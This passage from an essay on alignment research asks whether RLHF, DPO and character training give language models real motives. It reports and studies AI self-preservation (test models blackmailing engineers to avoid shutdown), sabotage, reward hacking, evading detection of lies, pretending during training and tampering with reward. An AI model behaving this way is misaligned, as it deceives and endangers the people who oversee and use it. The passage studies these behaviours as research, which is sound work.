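π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that rises with the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them 2 points higher, the same gap as between tea and coffee in the earlier example. The higher-scoring answer ends up exp(2/β) times as likely as the other. At β = 0.5, that is e⁴, or about 55 times, so the policy gives the higher-scoring answer 98 per cent of the time. At β = 1, it gives that answer 88 per cent of the time, which is how often the person chose tea. At β = 10, the ratio is e⁰·², or about 1.2, and the figure is only 55 per cent.

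The reward model, and so the learned description of what people prefer, is the same in all three cases, but its influence on the policy differs. That influence also depends on what the policy already does. If the reference policy gave the better answer once in 1,000 tries, even at β = 0.5 the trained policy would give it only about 5 per cent of the time. These figures assume a policy that maximises the objective perfectly, which real training only approximates.

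### What remains in the policy

After training, developers usually deploy the policy without the reward model, so correcting a mistake in the reward model doesn't change the system's answers until they train it again. An assistance-game robot, by contrast, stops serving tea as soon as it learns that the person no longer wants it.

So if RLHF gives a language model a motive, that motive is somewhere in the policy. The formula fixes how often an ideal policy gives each answer, but many mechanisms could produce the same frequencies. The network might estimate how much each answer would help the user or what a grader would approve of, or it might have thousands of separate habits, such as apologising after a complaint. Anyone who has both the policy and the reference policy can recover the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, by calculating β ln(π/π_ref), which is the basis of a method called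 direct preference optimisation. The network itself may not do anything like this calculation.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people should not assume that a system trained with reward will want reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the robot's tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up, because the robot is responding to the rubbish at those moments. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it would have a reason to seize the button only if it already cared about having its tendencies strengthened, and nothing in its training has made it care about that.

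Turner and Quintin Pope built this idea into shard theory, an account of how people and trained systems acquire values. A shard is a set of computations that past rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate. A toddler who has enjoyed juice develops a shard that activates when juice is in sight and steers the toddler towards the juice, not towards the brain's reward signal. On this view, RLHF could leave a language model with one shard that favours honesty and another that favours pleasing the user, and which one prevailed would depend on the conversation.

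If Turner is right, adding reward can make a system care about the things that earned the reward. But several things earn it together, so the robot could come to care about clean floors, full bins or a satisfied trainer, and its training record would be the same in each case. His example also depends on the robot never having acted on thoughts about the button. Language models are trained on text about graders and reward models before RLHF starts, so a model may consider what a grader would like, write an answer to match and score well. Training would then strengthen that way of thinking too.

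A later paper that Turner co-wrote, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), makes his point about mechanism less reassuring. He and his colleagues prompted a model to cheat on coding tasks, discarded every answer that cheated, and trained the model on the rest with the prompt removed. The model cheated more afterwards. They suggest this happened because the honest answers still contained reasoning about cheating, which the training strengthened.

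### Valence in a brain-like system

Turner's argument is weaker for a system that compares plans by how much reward it expects from them. Byrnes is concerned with a similar kind of system, which he calls "brain-like AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that learns by methods similar to the brain's. He expects researchers to build it eventually, and he has called RLHF only a very small step towards such an agent. He guesses that language models will level off before they become that capable, though he conceded in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that they hadn't levelled off yet.

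Byrnes's model of the brain has three parts. The cortex, roughly speaking, contains a learned model of the world and produces thoughts, including plans. The basal ganglia give each thought a valence, a positive or negative weight that determines whether a plan goes ahead. People learn these valences from an innate reward function, which he places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. This function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* traces every human desire, including desires for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to this reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis of the literature, but neuroscientists still disagree about much of the detail.

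The world model and the valences learn separately. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes their world model but not their desires. If they try a new activity and enjoy it, they acquire a desire to do it again. The architecture therefore builds in Hume's division between belief and desire. But reward keeps changing what a brain-like system wants, whereas the smile-counter's objective never changed.

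Byrnes thinks the brain updates its valences by something like temporal difference learning, a standard method that moves the value of each state towards the value of what follows it:

V(now) ← V(now) + α[r + γV(next) − V(now)].

Here r is any reward received at this step, α is the speed of learning, and γ is a discount for delay. Suppose that having a cup of tea ready is worth 10 and switching on the kettle is worth 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After the kettle has led to tea once, switching it on is worth 4.5. After a second time it is worth 6.75, and with repetition it approaches 9, so a means to an end acquires some of the end's appeal.

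### Making a machine love an idea

Byrnes introduces his 2023 plan with a thought experiment in which the person you admire most fully convinces you that the moon is wonderful. You might start collecting moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, and you would be horrified if a villain threatened to blow the moon up. In his model, these reactions all follow from one change, a high valence for the concept of the moon. He treats the valence of a thought as roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. If the moon has a valence of 8, a poster has a valence of 0 and each gets half the weight, then a moon poster has a valence of 4. The thought of the villain's plot begins with the moon present and ends with it gone. He suggests that the resulting drop in valence makes the thought unpleasant, though he isn't sure of the details.

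Actions and outcomes can be good, but it is odd to call the moon good. Byrnes agrees, but replies that all practical reasoning ends in a similar way, with something that already seems good or bad to you. If someone insists that you ought to put pebbles in your ears, you can keep asking why, and no answer will motivate you until it appeals to something of that kind.

His plan for an AGI uses the same trick:

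1. Let the system learn about the world until it has the concept of human flourishing, which it will need in order to understand people who talk about it.
2. Find the neural activity that goes with the concept, for example by showing the system videos in which people say the words.
3. Check, by studying when those neurons are active and what they connect to, that the activity doesn't just stand for somebody saying "human flourishing" in a video.
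4. Edit the valences so that this activity gets a very high one, and set the others to zero or let them fade.
5. Let the system carry on learning, so that useful steps such as recharging its battery acquire valence of their own.

Until step 4, the concept is a descriptive representation. The edit makes it directive without changing its content, and nobody has to write down what flourishing consists of. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) identifies this as one of the two best alignment plans available. John Wentworth proposed something similar in 2022, but according to Byrnes, Wentworth expects beliefs and desires to be mixed in one large learned structure. If so, there might be no separate list of valences to edit.

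Byrnes chose flourishing partly because developers could find the activity for it. They could instead make the system value being helpful and open to correction. But to find the activity for "I am being sincerely helpful", they would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour wouldn't show whether it was only pretending. Another candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Byrnes finds this so abstract that he can't tell which situations would be examples of it, and he doubts that a pattern-matching system could either.

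Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and lists many ways it could fail. Developers would have to make the edit after the system had grasped the concept but before it was able and willing to resist them. The system might prevent people from changing into something more than human, because "transhuman flourishing" is a poor match for the concept it has. It might also come to value battery charging and other useful steps for their own sake. Byrnes hopes that these steps will always have less valence than flourishing, just as the kettle never became quite as valuable as the tea. But a step that serves many ends, as money does, could become more attractive than any one of them.

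A system that loved the idea of flourishing might also make itself believe that everyone was already flourishing. Byrnes replies that it would judge any plan to deceive itself by its present valences. Someone who loves the moon, for example, wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and make themselves believe it was the moon. A commenter on Byrnes's proposal pointed out that people deceive themselves all the time. Byrnes's reply works for deliberate plans, but people rarely plan to deceive themselves. They avoid thoughts because they find them unpleasant, and a system that ran on valence could do the same.

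### Whether the motive comes from culture

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that people acquire most of their values by attaching motives to concepts they have already learned. Children learn concepts such as fairness from what people around them say, much as language models do from text, because these concepts help predict what people will say and do next. At that stage the concepts do little to motivate the children.

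Millidge describes two ways in which people come to be motivated by their concept of "good". First, they are praised for good conduct and blamed for bad conduct, so their brains learn to expect reward from whatever fits the concept. Second, when nothing urgent such as hunger is driving them, they can ask themselves what they should do and act on the answer their model of the world gives. Millidge says that this second route can bypass the reward system entirely, which is close to what anti-Humeans claim about moral beliefs. However, people must still be disposed to act on the answer, and a Humean would call that disposition a desire.

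Millidge also thinks that valence spreads between related concepts, which would explain why repeating a slogan works and why people's opinions on unrelated political questions are often correlated. He saw something similar in ChatGPT, which at the time would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not one about Donald Trump. He doubted that OpenAI's raters had ever judged such songs, and inferred that RLHF had attached approval to a much broader concept. This is a reasonable guess, but he hadn't seen the training data. He also acknowledged that users could trick the model into dropping its usual standards, so the attachment was far from complete.

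In his comments on Millidge's account, Byrnes objected to the emphasis on language, since people have no trouble valuing one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge answered that he meant abstract concepts in general. Byrnes also denied that well-fed people are short of innate rewards, because he counts impressing one's friends as a reward of the same kind as eating. He gave the example of his own desire to act with integrity. He thinks social drives first led him to see this as good, but the desire is now established, and he feels it to some degree even when he knows that nobody will find out.

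Their disagreement affects what developers would have to build. If culture supplies the values, developers mainly need good text and a reliable way to reward the concepts in it. If innate drives determine which parts of a culture people take up, developers may have to build something like those drives as well.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that culture, rather than instinct, explains why people now object to slavery, since almost nobody objected before the eighteenth century, though many saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes replied that innate drives make people want to absorb culture, especially from those they admire, and that successful moral movements always appeal to something people already feel, whereas nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. Both seem right, since human instincts leave a lot open but still rule some things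 out. A language model absorbs culture without those innate drives, because developers train it to predict what people write.

### Reward as evidence

Byrnes and Millidge think reward creates desires. Wentworth and Lorell suggest in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) that reward instead gives people evidence about values they already have but don't fully know. When someone says "I thought I wanted that, but it was disappointing", they seem to be correcting a belief about their own values.

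Their example is a person who eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. They taste good, so he concludes that he values them. Then he hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. Next he hears that they are healthy. This produces no pleasure or disgust, but he already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate again. Finally he reflects that he would feel disgusted by any insect, whatever his values were, and decides that his disgust was weak evidence of what he values.

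The last step is a standard inference called explaining away. Suppose he starts out 30 per cent sure that escamoles are bad by his own values. He will feel disgust with probability 0.9 if they are bad and 0.1 if they aren't. Feeling disgust therefore raises his confidence that they are bad to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79 per cent. Once he realises that insects would disgust him with probability 0.8 even if they were fine by his values, his confidence falls to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or 33 per cent, which is almost where he began.

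On this view, a person is rather like Dewey's value learner, with reward as the evidence about their values. The same gap remains, because a Humean would say that the person must already want to do whatever their values favour, and engineers would have to build that desire into a machine.

Feelings also don't always respond to explanations. Byrnes points out that people can go on fearing garden spiders after thousands of harmless encounters, because expecting to be afraid is enough to make them afraid, which seems to confirm the expectation. Wentworth and Lorell also allow that their diner may still feel some disgust and eat the escamoles anyway. People probably have both trained reactions and beliefs about which of those reactions to trust. A machine with only the reactions would come to want whatever set off its reward, including a broken sensor. A machine that treated reward as evidence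 could work out that the sensor was broken and ignore it. But it could also explain away a reward signal that its designers were using to correct it.

### When training fits the reward too well

Byrnes thinks that a brain-like system would tend to learn to exploit its reward function. The more it learned, the more closely its desires would match that function, including the parts its designers got wrong. If people's feedback counted towards the reward, the system could get more of it by kidnapping their families and demanding praise. Turner's robot had no reason to seize the button because it had never been rewarded for thinking about it. Byrnes's argument requires only that the system keep trying things and learning from the results, even if it doesn't want reward at the outset.

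Suppose, with invented figures, that a lie earns a system 5 points of reward if nobody notices and loses 20 if somebody does, while the truth earns nothing. If people notice one lie in ten, the average lie earns 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points, and the system learns to lie. If they notice one in four, the average lie loses 1.25 points, and the system learns to avoid lying, or at least to avoid the sorts of lies that people notice. Byrnes expects the system to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because getting caught has an immediate effect on how people react. Some researchers hope it will learn honesty first because that is the simpler rule, but Byrnes doubts this because both rules require the system to keep track of what others believe.

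A system with good desires might protect them, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He cites Turner's hopeful version of this idea, in which an AI learns to manage changes to its own values. But a system with bad desires could protect them the same way.

Developers could also stop the training early or limit how far it goes. The β in RLHF does something like this, and how much it protects depends heavily on its value. Suppose the reward model has a flaw and gives some nonsensical answer 10 points more than any sensible one, and the reference policy would produce that answer once in a million tries. At β = 10, the ideal policy produces it about three times in a million. At β = 1, it does so 2 per cent of the time. At β = 0.5, the setting that made the better of two answers almost certain, it does so more than 99 per cent of the time.

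Byrnes says this is a limit on behaviour, whereas he wants to limit changes in desire. He wants to visit Paris, for example, but has never been, so the desire may not have affected his behaviour. He grants that the distinction is blurry for systems trained with RLHF. He also thinks that keeping an AGI's behaviour close to what people have already approved would prevent it from devising the new strategies he expects people to need from it.

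### When the concept comes apart

Once the training stops, the system has desires that refer to concepts, and those concepts change as it learns more. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, which fits some of what people mean by helping and conflicts with the rest. New technology would produce far stranger cases, and a system that wanted "human flourishing" would have to decide how the concept applies to them.

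He thinks that people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When they ask whether a strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own moral feelings, whereas an edited AGI would have only the associations it had learned for the phrase. Language models give sensible answers about science-fiction scenarios, but he argues that these scenarios aren't really new to them because the internet is full of science fiction.

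The commenter who had raised slavery doubted that people do much better. Ancient Egyptians would presumably be appalled that nobody now worships Ra, and we can't easily show that they would agree with us if they thought about it long enough. The commenter added that models such as Claude Opus already reason about unfamiliar cases from moral intuitions that they must have acquired somewhere. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about this part of the problem wrongly.

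By 2026 Byrnes had become much more pessimistic about editing desires. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a dilemma. If the system keeps updating its desires from some source of reward, the reward will eventually diverge from what people intended. If it stops, the world and the system's understanding of it will change until its old desires no longer mean what they did. He finds both unacceptable, but if he had to choose, he would mostly let the desires keep changing, as people's do, and trust the system to protect the values that mattered most to it, which would help only if it had acquired good values by then.

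### Designing the reward instead

Byrnes has spent more time on the alternative of giving an AGI innate rewards modelled on the human drives behind compassion and the wish to be well thought of. In *My AGI safety research* he argues that this could work in principle, because at least a few people turn out wise and kind.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to explain what is special about these drives. An all-powerful being offers him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and give his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out. He wouldn't press it, because the mere thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant to him. An AGI whose reward depended only on its visible behaviour would lose nothing by pressing it. One commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5 per cent of people would keep pressing such buttons. Byrnes accepted this, since his argument only requires that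 it be possible for someone to care.

In 2025 Byrnes suggested that compassion survives partly because the brain stops updating it when nobody else is present. He still believes this, but now thinks he overemphasised the pause in updating, which by itself would lead to things like phobias rather than kindness. The difference in the aliens' case is that the reward depends on a belief about whether they are happy. The innate reward therefore connects a descriptive representation of others' welfare directly to motivation. It also gives people a reason to avoid noticing suffering, and Byrnes thinks they often do, because shutting someone out is more comfortable than sympathising with them.

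Sympathy alone wouldn't be enough, because a powerful system that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes therefore adds a reward for approval, which in people grows into pride in being honest or helpful. He worries that this pride depends on the risk of being caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself being caught, and a superintelligence might never have to worry about that. But people can care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, so pride may not need a real audience. He hasn't settled this question, and he doesn't know how to make sure that such a system would sympathise with the right things, rather than ignore people or devote itself to the welfare of teddy bears.

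Byrnes doesn't think today's language models need any of this. In his replies to comments on the 2025 essay, he says they are basically fine, mainly because they have learned to imitate people. He expects imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and eventually not to matter at all.

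## The view that learning to behave well leaves nothing to add

Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly safe because they imitate people. If he is right, that safety came from training the networks to produce certain kinds of text, during which they learned whatever helped. Developers didn't give them a motive the way he once proposed for a brain-like system, by locating a concept such as kindness in the network and attaching a valence to it. On the most optimistic reading, these models need no added motivational component.

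The argument starts from how training works. Training adjusts a network's weights according to how they affect its output, so a representation of what people value forms because it helps the network choose what to produce. Bensinger's genie had an accurate description of human values that its objective didn't use. A trained network has little opportunity to develop such an unused description, because training does nothing to strengthen a state that doesn't influence the output, though some by-products may survive anyway.

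### When a prediction is also an action

The café's stock system predicts drinks orders but doesn't act on its predictions. Suppose the owner connects it to the kitchen, which then makes whichever drink the system picks as the next order. The system picks tea 88 times in 100, as the customer does, so the customer usually gets tea. The forecast now works as a policy, although nobody gave the system a goal of pleasing anyone.

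Language models work like the connected system. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, and the network then predicts what follows. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model is continuing a novel in which a tenant can't pay his rent. Without information about the landlady, the model would have her let him off half the time. Because earlier chapters show that she is kind, it has her let him off nine times in ten. The model's representation of kindness changes what she does without anyone having to add a motive.

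The model also uses this representation when it writes a heartless bailiff in the next chapter, because it needs to represent what a kind person would say in order to keep him from saying it. Imitation therefore connects knowledge of values to output without favouring good values, so something else must determine whose words the model writes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

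Later training to behave well supplies a motive, if a motive is whatever makes a system act on one set of values rather than another. So even on this view, knowing about values isn't enough. The view is that once developers have trained a system to behave well, they don't need to do anything more to connect what it knows to what it does.

### Direct preference optimisation

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a policy on such comparisons without first building a reward model. The method, DPO, removes the reward from the RLHF objective in four steps.

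1. Start from the formula for RLHF's ideal policy, with the rescaling written out as division by Z(x):

   π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

   Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y.

2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

   r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

   This isn't yet usable, because nobody can add up a term for every answer a language model might give.

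3. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two rewards. Answers A and B respond to the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

   r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β ln[π(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)] − β ln[π(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)].

4. Call the right-hand side d. The formula now gives the probability that people prefer A as 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Train the policy to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

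   −ln[1/(1 + exp(−d))]

   over all the pairs in which people preferred A to B.

The last expression contains the policy being trained, the frozen reference policy and β, but no reward model. Suppose people prefer A to B 88 times in 100, β is 0.5, and the reference policy gives A 1 per cent of the time and B 4 per cent. The average is lowest when d is 2, the same gap as between tea and coffee. Because the reference policy is four times as likely to give B as A, the trained policy reaches that gap when it is e⁴/4, or about 14, times as likely to give A as B.

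Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely. The step is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly: its weight is 0.12 when d is 2 and 0.88 when d is −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. They tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters, and it did at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

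### One network in both roles

Rafailov and colleagues write that in direct preference optimization (DPO) the policy network "represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward". This looks like the best available counterexample to the view that an AI that has learned people's preferences still needs a reason to act on them. A separate reward model can go unused, or someone can reverse the sign of its scores. With DPO, everything the network learns from people's comparisons is a change in how it answers, so nobody could correct what it learned about which answers are better without also changing how it behaves.

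The same is nearly true of RLHF, since Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent every reward function the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish. So the separate reward model in RLHF is a stage in training, and a system can reach the same policy without it.

However, the network needn't contain a reward function that it uses. The formula for the implicit reward works for any change in behaviour. If developers trained a model to answer in rhyme, the formula would yield an implicit reward for rhyming, whether the model had come to value rhyme or had just formed a habit. The same difficulty arises with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners.

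DPO also leaves most of the network's knowledge about people unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to represent the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. They describe preference training as a way to select desirable behaviour from a model's much wider knowledge and abilities. A model trained this way still represents what flatterers and bullies want. It may also give an answer that it can predict users will dislike, if no comparison in its training penalised such answers. Its representation of a preference therefore motivates it only if the comparisons made that preference affect its behaviour.

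### Butlin's objection

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that some kinds of training can't produce goals, however good the resulting behaviour. Its example is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network receives an image, outputs an answer, receives the correct label and adjusts its weights. Its answer has no effect on which image comes next. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but neither has a goal.

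Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, the DeepMind network that learned to play Atari games. DQN's only feedback was the change in its score, not the correct move, and its moves affected what appeared on the screen next. It therefore had to learn moves that scored no points immediately but led to places where it could score. On Butlin's account, a system has goals only if its learning is sensitive to instrumental value in this way, meaning that the learning process uses information about what outputs lead to and promotes good results over a whole episode.

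A language model that has only learned to predict text fails this test. Its predictions don't change the text it is learning from, so it can't learn to choose a word for its effects. Butlin does see a route to agency for such a model. A chatbot that predicts how users will respond to each possible remark could take instrumental actions if it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and use both abilities to choose what to write. But a part that evaluates conversations looks very much like an added motivational component.

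DPO is an awkward case for this account. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says it works in a "supervised learning-like fashion", because the policy learns from pairs of answers that people have already compared. Nothing the policy writes during training affects what it sees next, so it seems not to have goals by Butlin's test. In RLHF, the model writes whole answers, each word affects the words after it, and a score at the end can reinforce an early word because of what it led to. RLHF would then produce goals and DPO wouldn't, even if both reached the same ideal policy.

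Butlin accepts results of this kind. He argues that if engineers used supervised learning to train a network to copy everything a reinforcement learning agent does, the copy still wouldn't be an agent, because agency depends on a system's history as well as its current dispositions. He may be right about goals in his sense, which are the standards by which we should judge a system's success. But he says he isn't describing the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. If the copy kept its promises in varied circumstances and despite competing pulls, as the original did, it would have a motive in the sense used here, whatever its history.

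Real copies are seldom that good. AssistanceZero, which was trained with a reward, helped far more than the network trained to imitate a human expert, though that network had little data to learn from. Butlin's distinction may therefore help predict which systems will cope when their actions change the situation, even if it doesn't mark a strict requirement for motivation. It also matters less for current models than for those he discussed, since developers now use a good deal of reinforcement learning. On his account, current models could have goals, but those goals would depend on what the training rewarded, which may be finishing tasks rather than respecting anyone's values.

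### Frankish and the chat game

In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), Keith Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". "Conative" means having to do with desire and will, so he claims that the models have plenty of beliefs and hardly any desires. He reaches this conclusion using an approach meant to favour the models, following Daniel Dennett in treating beliefs and desires as patterns that help us predict what a system will do, whatever is going on inside it.

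Frankish asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac's marriage. It replied that Balzac married in Berdychiv, that he wasn't in Rome that day, and that an admirer called Sally should go to Berdychiv if she wants to visit the town where her favourite author married. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted all these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

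Desires are different, he argues, because Dennett's method assigns a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform and warn each other because they depend on each other to survive. A language model has no needs, so he sees no reason to think that it wants to inform anyone. He credits it with one desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to reply in a way that people would find cooperative. Users can change the rules by asking for fiction or verse. He regards RLHF as training that makes the model better at the game.

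If Frankish is right, a model that gives honest answers has a motive, but honesty is only a rule of the game it is playing, and it would lie just as readily if the user asked it to. He concludes that people can't get such systems to regulate themselves by appealing to the systems' interests, because the systems have none, and that anyone who wants artificial general intelligence should start with social robots that have needs of their own.

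Frankish's argument depends on how little the models he discussed could do. He considers whether people might also only be playing the chat game, and answers that their words fit into a vast range of other behaviour, which we can't predict without attributing many more desires to them. Developers now connect language models to tools for sending messages and running programs. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic describe earlier tests in which models from several companies acted in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Blackmail isn't an obviously cooperative reply, but Frankish could say that the models were following the conventions of a thriller. The researchers similarly think that Claude took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in stories.

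### Whether the motive lasts beyond the conversation

Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein are more open to the idea that language models want things. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), they argue that text offers enough scope for action, since a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A ChatGPT model based on GPT-3 made more generous offers after playing the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't change its offers, but it asked for less as responder after playing the proposer.

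These adjustments suggest plans that take the other player into account. Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider them decisive, and they still call the evidence inconclusive in the version published in July 2026. The most serious difficulty they see is that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a system that pursues a stable goal by whatever means are available.

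They suggest two possible answers. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variety. Either answer would preserve the idea that models have desires, but neither gives much assurance that those desires are good. If every conversation creates a new agent, good conduct in one is limited evidence about the next. If the stable goal is to please the user, a model will be honest with users who like honesty but may not be with others.

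The same worry applies to the Assistant, because its kindness may belong to a character, as the landlady's does, and the network can write other characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions that xAI's chatbot Grok for a brief period sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of a character's name by giving Claude Sonnet 4 several versions of a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The versions differed only in the AI's name. The model misbehaved fairly often as Claude, but much more often under randomly chosen names.

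A motive should hold across varied circumstances, so a commitment that becomes much weaker after a change of name is not yet adequate as a motive. But people's conduct also varies with the roles they see themselves in, and a nurse who is sharper with her family can still genuinely care about her patients. The extent of the variation is what matters, and developers can try to reduce it.

### Carlsmith's reply

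Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to expect training on behaviour to work reasonably well. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote it, grants that an AI could know what honesty is without being motivated by it, citing Bensinger's genie. But language models have to understand concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness very early, before developers train their conduct. He thinks this difference from natural selection makes such concepts more likely to structure the models' motivations.

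This argument makes a motive built from human concepts more likely than one built from concepts that no person has. But "what the graders approve of" is as human a concept as "honesty", and a model learns both from the same text. Early learning could make both motives easier to acquire without changing their relative odds, as in the earlier comparison of 40 bits with 30.

Carlsmith's other evidence is that fairly basic methods have produced good conduct that carries over to at least somewhat unfamiliar situations. He complains that pessimists treat each incident of strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of further incidents as evidence that it is easy. He is right that both should count, but they don't necessarily count equally, because a model that had learned only to please its graders would also behave well most of the time.

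He doesn't think the motives have to be fully human, and he finds it quite plausible that a better understanding of current models would show their motives to be very strange. He wants an AI to follow instructions safely and reject opportunities to go rogue, which he thinks leaves more room for error than a goal the AI will pursue to the limit. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes that no person would make, but people can still rely on them for many purposes. On this account, developers need to instil dispositions to refuse certain actions, and they can train an AI's conduct directly without having to make it love the right vision of the future.

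Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples did not rule out. His argument also does not address an AI that only pretends to have the right motives during training. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down power if they are cleverer than people and have strange drives.

### Training on principles and character

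Kutasov and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence about which kinds of training make a model behave well in situations it was not trained on. They work for Anthropic, which sells the models they studied, and most of their experiments used two of its older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base model underlying them. Their main tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

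The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when they used new examples in which the assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasons for resisting. The assistant did the right thing in both sets, so the extra improvement came from the explanations.

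In a third set of examples, the assistant advised a user with an ethical dilemma, so the assistant itself faced no temptation. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of words) of these examples worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The result depended on Claude rewriting each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document describing the principles and character Anthropic wants it to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19 times as high.

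After the model learned to give good advice, its own behavior improved. This is hard to explain if it had learned only a list of forbidden acts. The improvement makes sense if its advice and actions drew on the same representation of what is right. A shared character would also explain it, since a good adviser in a story usually behaves well.

The researchers also trained a base model on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Most of this material looked like ordinary text and did not show the assistant at work. After general conversational training, a model trained on a large set of these documents and stories committed blackmail in 19 per cent of tests, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained without them. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

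Here a description changed what a system did without anyone attaching a reward to it. A Humean has a good answer to this apparent counterexample to Hume. The model was already disposed to write what an AI assistant would write, and the documents changed its beliefs about what such an assistant is like. They described Claude and other AIs, whereas value learning describes people. Every model in these tests had presumably already learned that people object to blackmail, and that hadn't been enough to prevent it. So a description can guide a system that is disposed to play a certain character if it describes that character.

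Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. A perfect score on a blackmail test doesn't rule this out. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that, according to Anthropic, its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards had achieved perfect scores on its blackmail tests. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling those tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

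Independent developers can now give a model some of this character as a separate part. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons to a network on artificial text that reflected a constitution. The text contained no harmful requests or attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, yet the add-ons made models better at resisting such tricks, especially in long conversations. An add-on trained on a base model also worked on the finished assistant built from that model. Users can set an add-on's strength. At zero, the model behaves as it did before, and higher settings make it more resistant to misuse but less willing to help with harmless requests.

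## Whether internal representations of right and wrong drive what language models do

Training can improve a model's behaviour without showing which internal states caused the improvement. A model might refuse to help with a fraud because something in it represents the fraud as wrong, or because it has learned to answer certain requests with an apology. Researchers can examine the internals of open models to distinguish these explanations, but they first need to know what would count as finding a motive.

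### A test for directive representations

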